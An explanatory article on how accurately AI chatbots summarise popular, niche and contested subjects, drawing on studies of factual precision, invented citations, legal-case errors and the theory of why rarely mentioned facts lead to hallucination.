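# Where AI summaries are reliable and where they fail: popular, niche and contested subjects

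## What does an AI system do when it summarises a subject?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini will summarise almost any subject on request. Their summaries tend to be accurate when many people have written about the subject, and to contain more errors when few have or when the sources disagree. Accuracy also depends on where the system gets its material, which can be the text its developers trained it on, a document the user supplies, or pages from the web.

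The program behind a chatbot is a large language model. Its developers collect a very large body of text, the training data, and use software to cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters, billions of internal numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. This repeats across the rest of the text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted 7.4 trillion tokens, about 27 terabytes, in the training data of OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public.

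A shorter round of training teaches the model to follow instructions. To write an answer, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts the next one. The model keeps only its parameters from training, not a copy of the data to look things up in. No step in the basic procedure checks whether a statement is true.

### Where the material comes from

*The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) tests long answers about rivers, natural disasters and car models. Its examples include the Yangtze, a very popular river that runs for some 6,300 kilometres across China, and the Pequonnock, an obscure one that runs for 27 kilometres through Monroe, Trumbull and Bridgeport in Connecticut.

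When an AI system summarises a subject from memory, it draws only on the model's parameters. Training text about the Yangtze is plentiful and repeats the basic facts in many wordings: it includes histories of China, reports on the Three Gorges Dam, and articles on shipping, floods and the extinct river dolphin. For the Pequonnock, the training text probably amounts to an encyclopedia article, some municipal documents, a few local histories and passing mentions in the news, though outsiders can only guess because most developers keep their training data secret. The name is also one letter away from that of the Pequannock, a river in New Jersey, which makes the two easy to confuse. The length of an answer gives little hint of this scarcity. When Braslavski and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 about rivers in English, its answers contained about 30 separate claims on average for the most popular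 rivers and 27 for the least popular.

A user can instead paste in or upload a document and ask for a summary of it. The document and the request together become the model's input, and the model predicts the text that follows. Its parameters don't change. With supplied documents, the model can have as much material for one of the two rivers as for the other. The Pequonnock River Initiative's *Pequonnock River Watershed Based Plan* (2011), produced by a partnership between the three municipalities, has more than a hundred pages on water quality, flooding and land use, which is ample for a one-page summary.

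When an AI system summarises a subject using search, it finds the documents itself. It sends one or more queries based on the request to a search engine and copies text from some of the results into the model's input. The model then writes an answer from that text, usually with links. A search for the Yangtze returns far more pages than the system will use, many of them written independently. A search for the Pequonnock returns few, and some of those are duplicates. One result, *Pequonnock River (Connecticut)*, on a fishing website, reproduces the opening of the river's online encyclopedia article almost word for word, so it is not an independent source. Some searches fall into a data void, where credible pages are so scarce that the results fill with whatever happens to be online.

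Commercial products mix these methods, and a chatbot with search may still use memory to fill gaps in the pages it finds. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the methods separately, scoring the same models on factual questions from memory, on answers grounded in a supplied document, and on questions that call for a search tool. OpenAI's o3 scored 57% from memory, 36% on supplied documents and 75% with search. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31%, 62% and 73%. Because the three tests differ in difficulty, these scores don't show that o3 is better with search than with documents. But the models' ranking reversed between the memory and document tests, which means that a good record at one kind of summary is weak evidence about another. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

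### Faithfulness and factual precision

Faithfulness is agreement between a summary and the text it summarises, whether or not that text is true. Factual precision is the share of the separate claims in an answer that a reference source supports:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

If an answer makes 30 claims and the reference supports 24 of them, its factual precision is 0.8. Omissions do not lower this figure, so a short, evasive answer can score very well.

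Braslavski and colleagues automate the calculation in three steps. A language model splits the answer into short claims that each make sense alone. For each claim, software then picks the five most relevant paragraphs from a set of Wikipedia pages. Finally, the model checks whether any of those paragraphs supports the claim.

The Pequonnock River illustrates the difference between a summary's faithfulness to its source and its truth. According to the watershed plan, the river drains about 29 square miles. The online encyclopedia article gives about 80 acres, or an eighth of a square mile, which is too small by a factor of more than 200 and hardly possible for a river that crosses three municipalities. If a user supplies the encyclopedia article and the summary includes the 80 acres, the summary is faithful but false. If a summary from search gives the correct 29 square miles but links to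 the encyclopedia article, the claim is true but the cited page does not support it. A careful reader who follows the link will find a different number and may reject the correct one.

Factual precision has a related weakness, because it can only be as accurate as its reference. A test that relied on the encyclopedia article would mark 80 acres as correct and 29 square miles as an error. Braslavski and colleagues found a real case when they compared river lengths in models' answers with Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. In September 2025, Wikidata listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia gave its length as 156 miles.

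An incomplete reference can also lower an answer's score. In the same study, one GPT-5 sentence about Tropical Storm Edouard contained four claims, and the storm's Wikipedia page supported only one of them. Adding other pages from a Wikipedia search raised the count to three, which increased the same sentence's factual precision from 0.25 to 0.75. Little-known subjects tend to have short reference pages, so a low score for one of them can reflect errors in the answer, gaps in the page, or both.

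### Three things that "popular" can mean

Calling a subject popular or obscure mixes up how much people have written about it, how far the sources agree, and how fast the facts change. These can vary separately, and the two rivers do not differ consistently across all three.

Far more has been written about the Yangtze than about the Pequonnock. The Pequonnock is a niche subject in that sense, but it still matters because it floods often and runs through a city. The amount of text about a subject also depends on where one looks. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare knowledge, found no single agreed definition of it and sorted it by language, culture, specialist field and time. A subject can be prominent in one language and rare in another. Braslavski and colleagues measured the correlation between English and Chinese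 Wikipedia readership, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for natural disasters.

A contested subject is one on which credible sources disagree. Much has been written about the Yangtze, but there is still no agreement on which of two tributaries, the Tuotuo or the Dam Qu, is its source, and published lengths include both 6,300 and 6,374 kilometres. A niche subject can also be contested. Historians disagree about the Pequonnock's name, a Native American word that some take to mean "cleared field", others "broken ground" and others "place of slaughter".

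A river's course and length barely change in a human lifetime, and Braslavski and colleagues regard rivers as fairly stable subjects for a test. Water quality is less stable. In 2011, according to the watershed plan, about 80% of the Pequonnock failed minimum standards for recreation or for wildlife habitat, which the plan aimed to improve. A summary that presented this figure as current would match the plan but might be wrong about the river. Badhe and colleagues use the name "New Tail" for facts that arise after a model's training data ends. A model summarising from memory has no information about these facts, however famous the subject.

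### How researchers measure popularity

The most direct way to measure a model's exposure to a subject is to count how often its training data mention that subject. Few researchers can do this. Mozafari and colleagues did it for OLMo, whose training data are public, but indexing the data took seven days on 16 computers with 380 processor cores each.

A subject's name is also an imperfect guide to which text is about it. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) note that "Buffalo" can mean the city or its football team, while "the team" can refer to the Buffalo Bills without naming them. They built a training set from English Wikipedia in which software labels each mention it detects with the thing it refers to. Searches using those labels stayed above 97% precision, while searches for matching text fell as low as 27%. A text search for the Pequonnock River using "Pequonnock"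 would also return a yacht club, an ironworks, a road and a bank, and would miss every sentence that uses only "the river". Rivers also share names with each other, which makes the problem worse. Braslavski and colleagues found 3,293 non-unique names among the rivers that have an English Wikipedia page, including eight Colorado Rivers.

Most studies use a stand-in instead. The most common is page views, the number of times people opened the subject's Wikipedia page over some period. Others are the number of links from other pages, the number of statements about the subject in Wikidata, and the number of Wikipedia's language editions that cover it. Page views measure what people read rather than what they write, but they correlate with what models produce. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability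 that each of 22 models assigns to a subject's name. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), page views correlate at 0.77 with how well models recognise a subject, compared with 0.50 for the number of language editions, but the 0.77 figure is based on only 78 questions.

The stand-ins agree less well with one another. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three measures for 35,868 subjects: page views, mentions in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles, and incoming links in a network of verified facts. The rank correlations between the measures were between 0.24 and 0.35. ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 incoming links but only one mention in the sampled articles.

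Mozafari and colleagues report a much higher correlation, 0.76, between page views and mentions in OLMo's training data. Their design probably raised this figure. For each of five kinds of subject, they kept the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned out of 5,000 and left out the middle, where ranking is hardest. Among the least mentioned subjects alone, the correlation drops to 0.10, and for places it is slightly below zero. Among the most mentioned, a group of the same size, it is 0.41. So page views can distinguish a famous river like the Yangtze from a small one like the Pequonnock, but they can't show whether a model's training data contained more about the Pequonnock than about another small river. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which also relies on page views, calls them a "reasonable but imperfect proxy" and predicts that a more direct measure would show stronger effects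 of popularity.

Even when a subject is popular, some facts about it can be rarely mentioned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives the founding years of towns as an example. A town's name appears in weather, sport and transport reports, while its founding year typically appears only in the "History" section of its Wikipedia page.

How a study measures popularity may also affect what it finds. Accuracy generally rises with popularity, but when *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped subjects by their number of Wikidata statements, the precision of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.69 in the least popular group to 0.62 in the most popular. The measure can't fully explain this fall, because the precision of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 rose across the same groups.

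However they measure popularity, researchers usually divide subjects into a head (the most popular), a torso (the middling) and a tail (the least popular). Braslavski and colleagues rank subjects by page views and set the tiers so that each receives a third of all views. Readers concentrate so heavily on famous rivers that the head contains only 81 of the 40,914 rivers with an English Wikipedia page, or 0.2%. For car models, the head contains 267 of 7,347. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* instead compares the top fifth with the bottom fifth, so "tail" can cover different sorts of subject in different studies.

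Tests of tail subjects usually leave out the most obscure ones. Braslavski and colleagues excluded very short and unfinished Wikipedia pages because they had nothing to check an answer against. Of the roughly 426,000 rivers in Wikidata, fewer than one in ten have an English Wikipedia page. The Pequonnock, a tail subject in their test, is still better documented than most rivers in the database.

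## How much does accuracy fall when a subject is little known?

When a language model writes from memory, it usually makes more errors about little-known subjects than about famous ones. In Braslavski and colleagues' test of rivers, natural disasters and car models, Wikipedia supported 74% of GPT-5's claims about the most popular rivers but only 50% of its claims about the least popular. Part of that gap comes from how the test counts. The size of the gap also varies between tests, depending on the model, the kind of subject and whether the model may decline to answer.

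### Rivers, disasters and cars

*FActScore* (2023) introduced the practice of splitting a long answer into single claims and scoring the share that are supported. It asked models to write biographies of 183 people of varying popularity. Human judges checked the claims first, and software then approximated their scores. A model's overall score is the average share of supported claims across the people it writes about, so declining to write about an obscure person doesn't lower the score.

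Most other tests that sort subjects by popularity, such as PopQA, use short questions with a single right answer. These questions are easier to mark but less like a request for a summary.

Braslavski and colleagues extended the method to 1,000 rivers, 1,000 disasters and 1,000 car models. The head, the best-known group, has 81 rivers, 20 disasters and 100 cars, while the tail, the least-known, has at least 700 of each. The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD and the Honda CR-V are in the head, and the 2010 Salang avalanches in Afghanistan and the Moskvitch 402, a Soviet car, are in the tail. GPT-5 and two much smaller models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), wrote about every subject in English. Another small Llama model then extracted the claims and checked them, which took 36 hours on one graphics card for each model's answers.

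The table gives factual precision in English, with each subject's own Wikipedia page as the reference.

| Model | Subjects | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Rivers | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | Disasters | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | Cars | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 | Rivers | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 | Disasters | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 | Cars | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
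| Qwen 2.5 | Rivers | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Disasters | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Cars | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Precision falls from head to torso and again from torso to tail in all nine rows. The small models lose the most precision. For example, Wikipedia supported only a quarter of Llama 3's claims about obscure rivers. For rivers and disasters, GPT-5 scored lower on tail subjects than either small model did on head subjects, so on these averages a small model's summary of the Yangtze would be more reliable than GPT-5's summary of the Pequonnock.

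The kind of subject affects accuracy about as much as its popularity does. GPT-5 was more accurate on torso disasters, such as the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, than on the most famous rivers. For disasters, nearly all of the drop in accuracy comes between torso and tail, whereas for rivers, accuracy falls by about the same amount at each step down in popularity.

The three models also wrote in Chinese about the subjects that have a Chinese Wikipedia page, and all scored lower overall than in English. Llama 3's score fell from 0.39 on well-known rivers to 0.15 on little-known ones. GPT-5's gap between well-known and little-known subjects looked smaller than in English. Its score fell from 0.50 to 0.35 for rivers, from 0.45 to 0.39 for disasters and from 0.45 to 0.40 for cars.

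This doesn't mean that obscurity lowers GPT-5's accuracy less in Chinese. The tiers follow English page views, which are a poor guide to Chinese readership, especially for disasters. There may be little Chinese text about some "head" disasters and a lot about some "tail" ones. The automated checking is also less reliable in Chinese. When the researchers translated the FActScore claims and their evidence into Chinese, the software put average precision at 53.9%, while human judges put it at 61.7%.

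### Unsupported claims are not always false

Wikipedia pages on little-known subjects are often short, so a gap between tiers could appear even if a model's answers were equally true in all of them. Braslavski and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding the results of a Wikipedia search to the evidence. GPT-5's gap between head and tail shrank from 0.24 to 0.13 for rivers, from 0.25 to 0.14 for disasters and from 0.14 to 0.08 for cars. The tail scores barely moved, however, so the smaller gaps are not good evidence that missing pages had caused nearly half of the original difference. For rivers, the tail rose from 0.50 to 0.53 while the head fell from 0.74 to 0.66, which cannot reflect a drop in accuracy because extra pages do not make a true claim false.

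The more likely cause is the checker, which is given only five paragraphs for each claim. When more pages are searched, less useful paragraphs can displace the ones that previously confirmed or refuted a claim. Taking the higher of the two scores for each tier leaves a gap of 0.21 for rivers, close to the original. In Chinese, the same extra evidence widened GPT-5's gap for disasters from 0.06 to 0.31, which Braslavski and colleagues tentatively attribute to poor ranking of the evidence. The experiment therefore shows how much the score depends on retrieval, but it is little help in estimating how many unsupported claims are true.

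Shared names can have the opposite effect and raise the score of a bad answer. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley that mixes a man from American football with a swimmer of the same name. FActScore checks each claim separately, and Wikipedia supports each one for one man or the other, so the biography scores 100%. Braslavski and colleagues found that shared names become more common as subjects become less popular. Search results for a name can include pages about others who share it, so this flaw is most likely to inflate scores for little-known subjects.

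In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia from memory, starting with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model marked terms in each article that deserved their own articles, then wrote those, until it had produced about a million. Another model then extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and gave each claim one of three verdicts: Wikipedia supported it, contradicted it or left the question open.

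Two links away from Bush, Wikipedia supported 85% of the claims, contradicted 1% and did neither for 14%. Six links away, it supported 56%, still contradicted only 1% and did neither for 43%. Wikipedia's coverage also falls with distance from Bush, though distance is not a measure of popularity. Of the sampled subjects, 92% had a page at two links and 51% at six. The figures for support include only subjects with a page.

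Saeed and Razniewski conclude that GPT-5-mini did not state more falsehoods as it moved farther from the starting subject, and that the evaluation could no longer check what the model had stored. Their figures do not establish that. Six links out, anywhere from 56% to 99% of the claims could be true, depending on how many of the claims that were neither confirmed nor contradicted are true. The low rate of contradiction does not show that errors were rare, because short pages seldom contain enough detail to contradict a claim. A page about a river, for example, could refute an invented tributary only if it listed the real ones.

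Saeed and Razniewski checked claims about 311 subjects that have no Wikipedia page against 133 vetted websites. The sites supported 58% of the claims, contradicted 0.6%, and neither supported nor contradicted 42%.

### What river lengths add

Numerical answers avoid part of this problem because their error can be measured. Braslavski and colleagues used software to extract the river's length from each English answer and compared it with the length in Wikidata, so no model had to judge whether a paragraph supported a claim.

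The small models' average percentage error on river length was much higher for obscure rivers. Llama 3's error rose from 7% on well-known (head) rivers to 63% on obscure (tail) rivers, and Qwen 2.5's rose from 3% to 80%. Missing evidence can't explain the increase, because every river in the comparison has a recorded length.

GPT-5's errors follow a less regular pattern, averaging 10% in the head, 4% in the torso and 17% in the tail. A single wrong reference value can distort an average percentage error, and Wikidata contains some wrong values. For example, its length for the Chicago River is so inaccurate that a correct answer would count as an error of about 9,650%, which would add 23 percentage points to an average over 420 rivers. One or two smaller mistakes like this could explain why GPT-5 seems worse on famous rivers than on middling ones.

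Errors in kilometres are less affected by that problem. GPT-5's root mean square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, was 51 kilometres in the head, 67 in the torso and 99 in the tail. The error nearly doubled from head to tail even though tail rivers are generally shorter.

GPT-5 may also have skipped some of the harder cases. The comparison includes lengths from 507 of Qwen's answers about tail rivers but only 420 of GPT-5's. Either GPT-5 left out at least 87 lengths that Wikidata records, or the software failed to spot them. For head rivers, only a handful of GPT-5's lengths were missing. If GPT-5 left out the lengths it was least likely to get right, the figures for tail rivers overstate how reliably it remembers them.

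### Newer models that may say less

In *Beyond Questions*, by contrast, the precision of GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, was slightly higher for the least popular subjects than for the most popular, as the previous section noted. The model's instructions help explain why. It was told to list every fact it had about a subject, but to expect 50 to 100 facts for a very popular one and perhaps only 5 or 10 for a less popular one. It was also told to return an empty list if it did not know the subject.

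A model that follows these instructions can keep its precision high on niche subjects by saying little. Recall, the share of facts in the reference that the answer covers, shows how much the model leaves out. The table shows both measures for three groups of 200 subjects each.

| Model | Measure | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
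| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.4 covered less of the relevant information on little-known subjects than on popular ones, but the reference supported its claims at least as often. DeepSeek did worse on both measures as popularity fell. Llama 4 Scout covered so little of any subject that popularity made no visible difference. Each precision figure is based on 500 sampled claims, so chance alone could shift it by 0.02 or 0.03, and GPT-5.4's precision may rise less for niche subjects than it appears to.

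A precision score measures both what a model has stored and how readily it includes doubtful material, as another experiment in *Beyond Questions* shows. The experiment varied how much reasoning Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did before answering. At the low setting, the model returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects, and at the high setting for only 15. From the low setting to the high one, precision fell from 71% to 54%, while recall rose from 17% to 31%. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so these changes did not come from a difference in what it had stored.

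An average over hundreds of subjects does not distinguish short answers from wrong ones. For example, in a preliminary run, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the architect, address and year of construction of the Donald L. Conner House. Claude Opus 4.6 made five claims about the house but left those details out. GPT-5.4 attributed it to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma, and the reference contradicted both statements.

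The test also leaves out very obscure subjects, since every subject has a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements. As an extreme case, the researchers made up 100 subjects, including the Valdora Strait and the Gulf of Varennes, and asked the models for facts about them. GPT-5.4 made claims for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

Later models may state more facts without stating them more accurately. *Beyond Questions* compared nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, and found that most of the overall improvement came from recall. Precision stayed between 60% and 86% and did not rise steadily. The comparison does not divide subjects by popularity, so it cannot show whether the accuracy gap between famous and obscure subjects has narrowed.

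### Invented references

Checking whether a cited article exists is easier than checking whether a claim about an obscure river is true, because academic databases list most publications. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, 2025) used such checks to compare citations about three mental disorders. In June 2025, researchers at Deakin University in Australia asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for six literature reviews, each with at least 20 references.

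The researchers chose major depressive disorder as the well-known subject, binge eating disorder as the moderately known one and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, as the least known. For each disorder, they asked for a general overview and, in a separate request, for information about treatments delivered digitally, such as by app or website. There have been more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder.

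The reviews contained 176 references. The researchers searched for each in Google Scholar and then, if necessary, in other databases, on publishers' websites and in the relevant issue of the journal. A reference counted as real if its title and authors closely matched an existing publication, even if other details were wrong. The researchers then checked the details of the real ones.

| Review | Invented references | Real references without errors |
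|---|---|---|
| Depression, general | 1 of 35 (3%) | 26 of 34 (76%) |
| Depression, digital treatment | 3 of 33 (9%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Binge eating, general | 6 of 36 (17%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Binge eating, digital treatment | 11 of 24 (46%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Body dysmorphic, general | 10 of 31 (32%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Body dysmorphic, digital treatment | 4 of 17 (24%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |

GPT-4o invented 6% of its references for depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which are both less familiar. Among the real references, 60% were free of errors for binge eating disorder and only 29% for body dysmorphic disorder (10 of 34, which the paper's abstract misprints as 20 of 34). Overall, 60% of the depression references were both real and free of errors, compared with 43% for binge eating disorder and 21% for body dysmorphic disorder.

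Narrowing the question had no consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, the share of invented references rose from 17% in the general review to 46% in the narrow one. For depression it rose from 3% to 9%, a difference of only two references. For body dysmorphic disorder it fell, and the real references were also much more accurate in the narrow review. A narrow question about a little-known subject may lead a model to a few often-cited papers, though Linardon did not test this.

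Some of the invented references would pass a quick check. GPT-4o supplied a DOI, the permanent identifier that links to an article online, for 33 of them, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles.

The study is small, and its statistical tests overstate how certain its results are. They treat the 176 references as independent, but GPT-4o wrote each review only once, in a single run, so one bad run could affect a whole list. The researchers tested only GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. They checked whether each source existed, but not whether it supported the sentence that cited it.

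*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) puts published rates at 18% to 95% of references, depending on the model and on how researchers asked. GPT-4o's overall rate of 20% is near the bottom of that range, so it is a poor guide to other models, and the difference between subjects is the more useful result.

*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) supports that pattern with a finer measure of popularity, a paper's citation count. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 recommended computer science references, the details it gave were more accurate for papers with more citations. Above about 1,000 citations, which very few papers reach, the model reproduced the details almost word for word. The required output format didn't let GPT-4.1 say it didn't know, so these results probably overstate how often it would invent a reference if it could decline.

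### Court cases

How often courts cite an earlier decision is another measure of prominence. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, sampled 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the US federal courts: district courts, courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. They put more than 800,000 questions to four models from 2023. The questions ranged from simple facts, such as who wrote the majority opinion, to whether a court had affirmed the lower court's decision or whether two cases agreed. On questions with a known answer, the error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

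All four models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court and the most about district courts. Some of that difference may come from the questions, because a Supreme Court citation identifies the court that decided the case, while a district court citation leaves 94 possible courts.

Comparing Supreme Court cases with one another removes this difficulty. Dahl and colleagues ranked the cases by PageRank, which gives a decision a high score when many cases cite it, especially if those cases are often cited themselves. The models' error rates fell as prominence rose. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, they fell only a little up to roughly the 90th percentile and much faster above it. Llama 2's error rate did not fall faster above that point.

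When asked who wrote an opinion, models also named certain justices far more often than those justices had written opinions in the sample. Llama 2 too often named Joseph Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion. For a little-known case, this wrong answer is plausible because Story did write many opinions.

Prominence did not explain all the differences in accuracy. Lawyers generally regard the District of Columbia's court of appeals as the most influential of the appeals courts, yet the models did worst on its cases. Among Supreme Court cases, error rates were highest for the oldest and newest and lowest for those from 1953 to 1969. The models did poorly on the newest cases because those cases were recent as well as less well known.

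These results describe models from 2023 and may not hold for current ones. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tests newer models on US case law, but it supplies a passage from an opinion and does not sort cases by prominence. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five holdings, or legal conclusions, the case is cited for. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a wrong one and added "none of these" as a sixth option. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the six text-generating models, chose a wrong holding 38% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, did so 86% of the time.

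This shows that current models can still settle on a wrong authority when the right one is missing, but not whether they do so more often with obscure cases. Demir also cites earlier research in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. A public tracker that Demir consulted lists 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. The list's growth does not measure accuracy, because it also depends on how many people use AI for legal work and how closely courts check their filings.

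## Why do rarely mentioned facts produce more errors?

A language model usually has to process a fact many times in training before it can reproduce that fact reliably. Many facts about little-known subjects appear only a few times in the training data, and many more never appear. When a user asks about one of them, the model still tends to answer, and it may supply details that belong to a better-known subject.

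### Counting the documents behind a question

Page views only approximate what a model was trained on. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted relevant training documents directly, using models whose training data was public. They used software to label the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of text. For each quiz question, such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they then counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence.

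Such a document may not contain the fact; it might describe Dante's exile from Florence but not his birth. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The counts are therefore rough, but random mismatches would tend to weaken a relationship between the counts and accuracy rather than create one.

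BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the questions correctly when about ten documents contained both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy did not correlate with how often the subject appeared, so a model can fail on a rare fact about a famous person.

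Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which shows that the questions are not confusing in themselves. But these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the comparison does not show how hard the questions are to answer from memory.

A retraining experiment tested the cause more directly. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text. They then picked 100 questions from each band of document counts and deleted every matching document, which removed about 30% of the collection. When they trained the same kind of model on the rest, it did much worse on questions that had originally had many matching documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that had originally had few, because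 both models did badly on them. The retrained model also went through 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to do as well as people on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents. They extended the trend across the BLOOM models and got more than 10^18 parameters, several million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. That estimate assumes that only size changes, but developers have since changed much else, including the amount of training data. The largest models of 2022 were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, compared with the 7.4 trillion that Mozafari and colleagues counted for OLMo.

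The researchers doubted that more text would help much, because different collections tend to have little text on the same subjects. They compared five collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the number of documents each had for the same questions. This may be one reason models from different developers do badly on the same subjects.

### What a single mention does in training

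Badhe and colleagues explain that training pushes a model's parameters towards a fact, on average, in proportion to the fact's share of the training text. Training therefore reinforces facts about the Yangtze often, while a fact about the Pequonnock gets only a handful of updates, which adjustments for unrelated text can overwrite. Models also store more features than they have separate dimensions for, so the features overlap, and the resulting interference affects rare features most.

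Training also rewards good general guesses. A model with no firm record of a fact can still improve its predictions by favouring whatever usually follows in similar sentences. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, whom a model may describe as a peasant because most people there were. Similarly, a model might describe a small New England river by giving a length, fish species and history of mills that are typical of the region but wrong for that river.

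Braslavski and colleagues found that models used a less varied vocabulary when they wrote about less popular disasters and rivers, though the difference was very small for cars. This is consistent with generic guessing but only weak evidence of it, because small rivers may have less to distinguish them.

The model can also lose a rare fact when it writes its answer. Many systems discard the least probable tokens at each step to keep the text coherent, and the correct token may be among them.

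### Facts that no pattern predicts

Repetition matters less for facts that follow from a rule. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call these systematic facts. One of their examples is that 572 is less than 120,523. A model that has learned how to compare numbers can get this right without having seen that pair. Arbitrary facts follow no such rule. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the model can't work it out from the rest of the data.

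For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

A method devised by the mathematician Alan Turing can be used to estimate, from a collection of text, how often a model will face an arbitrary fact that it has never seen. The chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of observations so far that are the only one of their kind. Suppose each observation is a mention of a person. If a person is mentioned only once, that mention would have been new to anyone who had read all the others. The share of such mentions therefore estimates how often the next mention will be of someone new.

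Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate:

singleton rate = prompts that appear exactly once with an answer ÷ all training examples

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once, so the singleton rate is 0.2. If prompts arrive in the same proportions as the mentions, about 20% will concern people whose birthdays are not in the collection. A guess at one of those birthdays has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Even a model that had memorised all 1,000 mentions would therefore be wrong on about 19.9% of prompts if it always answered.

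The unavoidable errors in this example concern people missing from the training data, not the 200 people themselves. The number 200 only indicates how many prompts will be about missing people. A real model will also fail to retain some facts that it saw once or a few times, as the results for BLOOM suggest, and this pushes its error rate above 20%.

### The lower bound

Kalai and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

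error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any prompt, N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. Each birthday prompt has 364 wrong answers and two acceptable responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term 2/E lowers the bound by about half a percentage point. The term with N accounts for random variation in which examples the training data included.

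The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Calibration is the match between how confident an answer is and how often such answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The theorem needs only a loose version of calibration. For all the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total frequency in the source of the training data. If the totals differ, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, so the first, long round of training tends to bring δ close to zero.

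For the 1,000 birthday mentions, the term with N is about 2.4, which puts the bound far below zero. The 20% figure in that example is therefore an estimate from Turing's method, and the theorem does not guarantee it. The guarantee becomes useful only with much more data. With the same singleton rate and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 8% for a million mentions and 18% for 100 million.

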